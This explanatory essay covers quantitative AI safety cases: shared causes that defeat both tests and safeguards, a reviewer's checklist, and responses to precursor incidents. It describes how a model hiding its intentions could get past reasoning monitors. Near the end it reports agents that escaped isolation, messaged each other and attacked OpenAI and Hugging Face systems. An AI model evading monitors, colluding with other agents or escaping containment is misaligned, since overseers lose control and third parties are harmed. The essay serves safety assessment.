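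Developers have less reason to list the evidence they decided not to collect, or the observations that would make them withdraw the case. Readers need the first list to tell whether the assessors judged a missing study not worth doing or never thought of it. And developers who haven't said what would make them withdraw the case can claim that any later surprise is compatible with it.

### A model summary

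This summary describes the invented company before it has run any of its four studies. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The mean probability that the agent causes an event killing at least 1,000 people within five years is below 1 in 1,000. |
| Mean risk under each structure | Original model: 4.2 in 10,000. Shared cause, in which whatever defeats the tests also defeats the safeguards: 3.3 in 1,000. |
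| Structure weights | 10% on the shared cause, with a range of 5% to 30%. The assessors recorded these before anyone calculated the risk, and an outside panel reviewed them. |
| Average risk | 7.1 in 10,000, or about 9 in 10,000 with a 2% reserve for a missing route that would carry a risk of 1 in 100. |
| Break-even weight | 20%, or 14% with the reserve. |
| Largest uncertainties, in order | The chance of a hidden harmful disposition (h), the choice of structure, the chance that the agent acts (a), the safeguards' miss rate (s). |
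| Not varied | The assumptions that new tools don't make the agent more likely to act and that theft and misuse add little risk. |
| Evidence not collected | The structural study, which comes next. Audits of h and staged attempts for s, which wait for its result. Trials of a, which would cost more than they are worth. |
| Grounds for withdrawing the case | The weight on the shared cause rises above 14%, the company retrains the agent or gives it new tools, or somebody finds a serious route to catastrophe that the register omits. |
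| Recommendation | Do not deploy yet. The claim fails at the upper end of the range of weights. |

The break-even weight falls to 14% because the reserve uses up part of the limit. A 2% chance of a risk of 1 in 100 contributes 2 in 10,000, which leaves 8 in 10,000 for the two structures. They apply in the other 98% of cases, so:

break-even weight = (0.0008 ÷ 0.98 − 0.00042) ÷ (0.0033 − 0.00042) = about 14%

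A report that included the reserve in its average but left it out of the break-even weight would make the claim look safer than it is.

The average risk is below the limit, but the recommendation also depends on the result for an assessor who gives the shared cause a weight of 30%. That assessor would calculate a risk above the limit, and the company has no evidence yet that the assessor is wrong. A reassuring result from the structural study would bring even this assessor's weight down to about 10%, and the claim would then hold across the whole range, even with the reserve.

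### Simplifications that are true enough

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this may no longer be true, because companies make decisions under time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent.

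Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want the writers of a safety case to identify its "felicitous falsehoods", which are deliberate inaccuracies that help people see how something works. The writers must then show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. Felicitous falsehoods differ from assumptions, which may turn out to be true, but the company can test both by replacing each one with something more realistic and checking whether the decision changes.

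The company's lognormal distributions, for example, allow probabilities above 1, but this barely affects the original model's mean, so that simplification is true enough.

The original model also treats the uncertainties about a and s as independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, the model's mean would rise from 4.2 to 5.2 in 10,000, and the average over both structures would rise from 7.1 to 8.0 in 10,000. That average is still below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the independence assumption is good enough here, but it would not be if the limit were 7.5 in 10,000.

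The company needs evidence that the safeguards probably work normally against an agent that has passed its tests. It can't defend this assumption as a harmless simplification, because replacing it with the shared cause takes the mean well over the limit.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to write a personal statement of what they understand. It includes a register of things they don't fully grasp, with a note on whether the decision depends on each. An executive who doesn't know how to fit a lognormal curve to an expert's answers could reasonably rely on someone who does, but shouldn't sign without being able to explain why a shared cause would make the safeguards useless.

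To test this understanding, an examiner could ask the decision-maker to explain part of the case in their own words, defend it without AI assistance, or predict how the conclusion would change if a piece of evidence were weaker. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on a fictional scenario, in which a robotics company considered letting an AI coding agent write code for its products, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were able to apply the method, and doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They have not yet given the tests to decision-makers, so nobody knows whether they would catch someone who had only memorised the case.

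### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can often spot a fault without rebuilding the risk model.

| Fault | Sign | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| One interval covers both parameter and model-form uncertainty | The interval shrinks every time the company runs more tests of the same kind | What is the result under each structure? |
| The assessors assume independence without evidence | They multiply failure rates from separate tests | How often does the second safeguard miss what the first one missed? |
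| The assessors set the weights after seeing the result | The weights have no date, or sit just below the break-even figure | Where is the original record of the weights? |
| The case puts conservative inputs inside an optimistic structure | Every input is at the pessimistic end of its range, but there is only one structure | What would ordinary inputs give under a worse structure? |
| The assessors fixed an important input | It appears in the formula but not in the ranking | How uncertain is its value? |
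| Near-copies pad the list of structures | Several structures give almost the same result | Which of them share a weight? |
| The writers have smoothed away doubts | Nobody disagrees with anything in the report | Which experts objected, and to what? |

It can be easy to test whether two safeguards fail independently. Suppose each misses one dangerous request in 100. The company would need about 3,000 joint trials without a joint failure to test directly whether both fail on fewer than one request in 1,000. It could instead collect 100 requests that the first safeguard missed and send them to the second. If the misses are unrelated, the second safeguard should miss about one of them. It would miss five or more by chance only about once in 300 such tests, so that result would be strong evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

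Conservative inputs are harder to criticise because they look cautious. If the company fixes the safeguards' miss rate at 0.3, the top of its 90% interval, and keeps the original model, the mean risk rises to just under 1 in 1,000. The company can then say that its claim holds even on a pessimistic view of the safeguards. In the model with a shared cause, however, the mean risk is still 3.3 in 1,000. The higher miss rate allows for safeguards that are somewhat worse than expected, but not for an agent they can't stop at all.

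A late change to a weight can reverse the result without appearing in the final report. With a weight of 25% on the shared cause, the company's mean risk would be 1.1 in 1,000. If the assessors saw that figure and lowered the weight to 15%, the mean risk would fall to 0.85 in 1,000. They may have a good reason for the change, but they should record that reason and publish both results.

The last fault in the table resembles what Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call pathological coherence, where a case is coherent only because its writers have suppressed something. They suggest asking whether the writers have left out awkward facts, admitted doubts in one section but ignored them in the conclusion, or made the argument work by narrowing the system's boundary. The company could narrow the boundary by declaring theft of the agent outside the scope of its case. That might lower its calculated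 risk without making the agent any harder to steal.

### Objections to safety cases as a practice

Reviewers usually see a safety case when the system already exists, which some safety engineers think is too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries without its central idea, which is that the case should develop with the system from design to retirement. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as checking how engines cope with bird strikes are only one step. Much of the AI literature instead presents a system as safe because its developer looked for problems before release and found none.

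Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision somebody has already made. The same could happen with a checklist if developers learn to write reports that pass it.

Timing also affects structural uncertainty. Once the company has trained its agent and built its safeguards, assessors can only estimate how likely the two are to share a weakness. At the design stage, engineers could have made a shared weakness less likely, for instance by basing the monitor on a different model. If that reduced the weight on the shared cause from 10% to 3%, the mean risk would fall from 7.1 to about 5 in 10,000.

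Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some work on AI safety cases, including work by Buhl and colleagues, covers earlier stages, but they find that coverage thin. They also object to a proposal for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risk at the next.

Some organisations can't go back to the design stage. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a scenario in which a robotics company buys a finished model and never sees how its developer trained it. They conclude that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which customers could build into their own, but that developers don't currently provide one.

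Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that publishing only safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects", because a researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. He also expects developers to write bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing this out would be enough to trigger strong action.

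He would prefer companies to publish a risk report that gathers the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk. A safety case could go inside the report, where its critics could respond to it. He also wants developers to say when they can no longer make a convincing case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already expect a safety case to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version of the practice. Renaming the safety case a risk report may also not help, since an employee who is reluctant to mention a dangerous capability in one may be just as reluctant in the other. But neither reply removes the underlying incentive, because a company that wants to release its product will still choose who writes the document.

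Another remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe and which reviewers read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of this too. They point out that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

Reporting each structure separately builds some of this opposition into the safety case, because the assessors have to calculate what happens if their preferred model is wrong. They could still choose a weak alternative model. Letting an outside critic add at least one structure to the list would make that harder.

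### How developers describe structural doubt

OpenAI has proposed that companies start documenting safety before release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. OpenAI is in effect acknowledging model-form uncertainty, since a risk model that suited the last generation of systems may omit something about the next.

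Some of the guidelines address particular structural doubts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should set thresholds that would block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from IT之家, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. That would help assessors find shared causes. For example, if one flawed model graded the training of both an agent and its monitor, the two could have the same blind spot.

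The guidelines also ask for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why, and for "residual risk completeness". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but worries that they rely on listing risks one by one. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His list of highlights doesn't mention calculating the risk under rival structures or recording structure weights.

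The guidelines are more specific about who decides. IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These are all company employees, and Mowshowitz would also involve the board and the technical staff.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the kind of separation between stages that Feakins and colleagues criticise. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process, with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to outside customers. OpenAI says it has now introduced safety cases and uses four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the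 harm.

A reviewer would want to know how often the layers fail together. OpenAI says its monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do. A model that left its intentions out could get past both the monitor and any alignment test that relied on the same reasoning. OpenAI measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment, which provides evidence about this possible shared cause of failure. Testing the layers against the same attempts to get past them would provide more evidence.

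In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety arguments and wrote that a full safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound is only as reliable as the list of model structures behind it. Anthropic's first Risk Report considers catastrophic risks one at a time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the report omits some risks, and it proposes adding a "Risks Not Considered" section with a reason for each omission. Like the repository assessors' record of exclusions, this section would help outsiders check for completeness, but it wouldn't show whether the risks that Anthropic did consider depend on one another.

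Google DeepMind has published a component safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues started the robotics scenario from that case and a 2026 review led by one of them. In their version, they withdrew an inherited justification for relying on oversight of the agent's code. They also raised three challenges to the claim that the company could take the system down in time: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the agent's capabilities during the period the claim covers, and code already in products customers had bought.

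More data on how often reviewers catch bad code wouldn't resolve any of these challenges, because the challenges concern how the model fits into a particular company and its products. A safety case for a model can therefore be sound by itself and still not support a claim about the product.

### When to reopen the case

A safety case can go out of date because the system has changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The second condition would prompt a revision if the company's assumption about new tools failed, whereas a six-monthly review could miss the failure for most of that period.

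OpenAI has also suggested reviewing safeguards at fixed levels of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at planning without triggering a review based on perplexity alone. For the first limit, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which is closer to the assumption that a safety case depends on.

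### Learning from precursor events

New evidence, such as a precursor event, can also undermine a case when the system hasn't changed. A precursor event is an observable, less serious event whose expected frequency depends on which candidate structure is correct. For the company, it might be a minor unauthorised action, such as the agent opening a file unrelated to its task, that got past the tests and safeguards but that staff later found in the logs.

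Suppose the company tries the agent on its own network for three months. The assessors write down beforehand that they would expect at least one such event with a probability of 50% under the shared cause and 5% under the original model. (These figures are also invented.) Starting from a weight of 10% on the shared cause:

weight after an event = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%

weight after a quiet period = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 5.5%

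An event would raise the mean risk to 1.9 in 1,000, nearly twice the limit, while a quiet period would lower it only to 0.58 in 1,000. The event has a larger effect because it is ten times as likely under the shared cause as under the original model, whereas a quiet period is only about twice as likely under the original model as under the shared cause. After one event, four quiet periods would be needed to bring the weight on the shared cause back below 10%. Even if the company's structural study had already given a reassuring result, a single event would raise that weight from about 3% to 22%, enough to withdraw the case.

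These calculations change only the structure weight and hold the distributions of h, a and s fixed, but a real event could affect those too. If the logs showed that the agent had a harmful disposition, h would be 1, and with a weight of 53% on the shared cause, the mean risk would be about 7 in 100.

The quality of the monitoring also matters. If staff had a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a period without a real event, a reported event would raise the weight to only 30%, though the mean risk would still be above the limit. If they noticed only one in five real events, a quiet period would lower the weight only from 10% to 9.2%.

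Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if something prevents it. That would give assessors more events to learn from, but they need to interpret them carefully. Suppose the safeguards block a serious attempt by the company's agent. The strict version of the shared cause rules this out, so the original model must be the better description. But the company now also knows that the agent has a harmful disposition and acts on it. The agent would be far too dangerous to use, because if it tried again, the safeguards would have about a one in eight chance of missing the attempt.

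Public incident reports rarely contain enough information for this kind of update. OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in September 2026 and promised to publish more. An incident can qualify without causing harm or showing a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so the reports can include useful precursors. But The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. The reports can suggest a structure that nobody had considered, but to update that structure's weight, assessors would also need to know how many runs there were and how likely anyone was to notice and report an event.

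A lack of published incidents is weaker evidence still. The Standard notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for managing incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, under the practices companies should share near-misses as well as incidents with the government, and preserve model weights and test environments so that investigators can examine them. If many companies did this and also recorded how much they ran their systems, assessors could begin to estimate how often precursors occur.

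### When isolated agents worked together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Someone who believed the agents were isolated could have treated each one as a separate trial. Suppose every agent had a 1% chance of joining an attack, independently of the others. We would then expect about 12 of the 1,200 to join, and the chance of more than 30 joining would be below one in 100,000. But once agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, so the average rate for an agent working alone is a poor guide to the worst case. Better estimates of that rate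 wouldn't have corrected the mistake of treating the agents as independent.

The same dependence affects how much an assessor should learn from the incident. Because the agents influenced one another, it is more reasonable to count one incident than 700 separate precursor events. Counting 700 would make the company's assessors virtually certain of a shared cause.

The company's assessors also did not write down in advance how likely such an incident would be under each structure. If they now judge it twice as likely under the shared cause, the weight on that structure rises from 10% to 18%, which is above the 14% in the summary. If they judge it only 1.2 times as likely, the weight rises to 12%, and the case still holds. Either judgement might be defensible, because the incident involved another company's agents in a different setting. The assessors should publish the result for both.

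OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which confines a model to a restricted computing environment, to contain its models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests let OpenAI measure whether the independence assumption holds, at least for the models and methods it tries. A more capable model might find a channel that earlier ones missed, so OpenAI would need to repeat the tests before relying on the isolation again.
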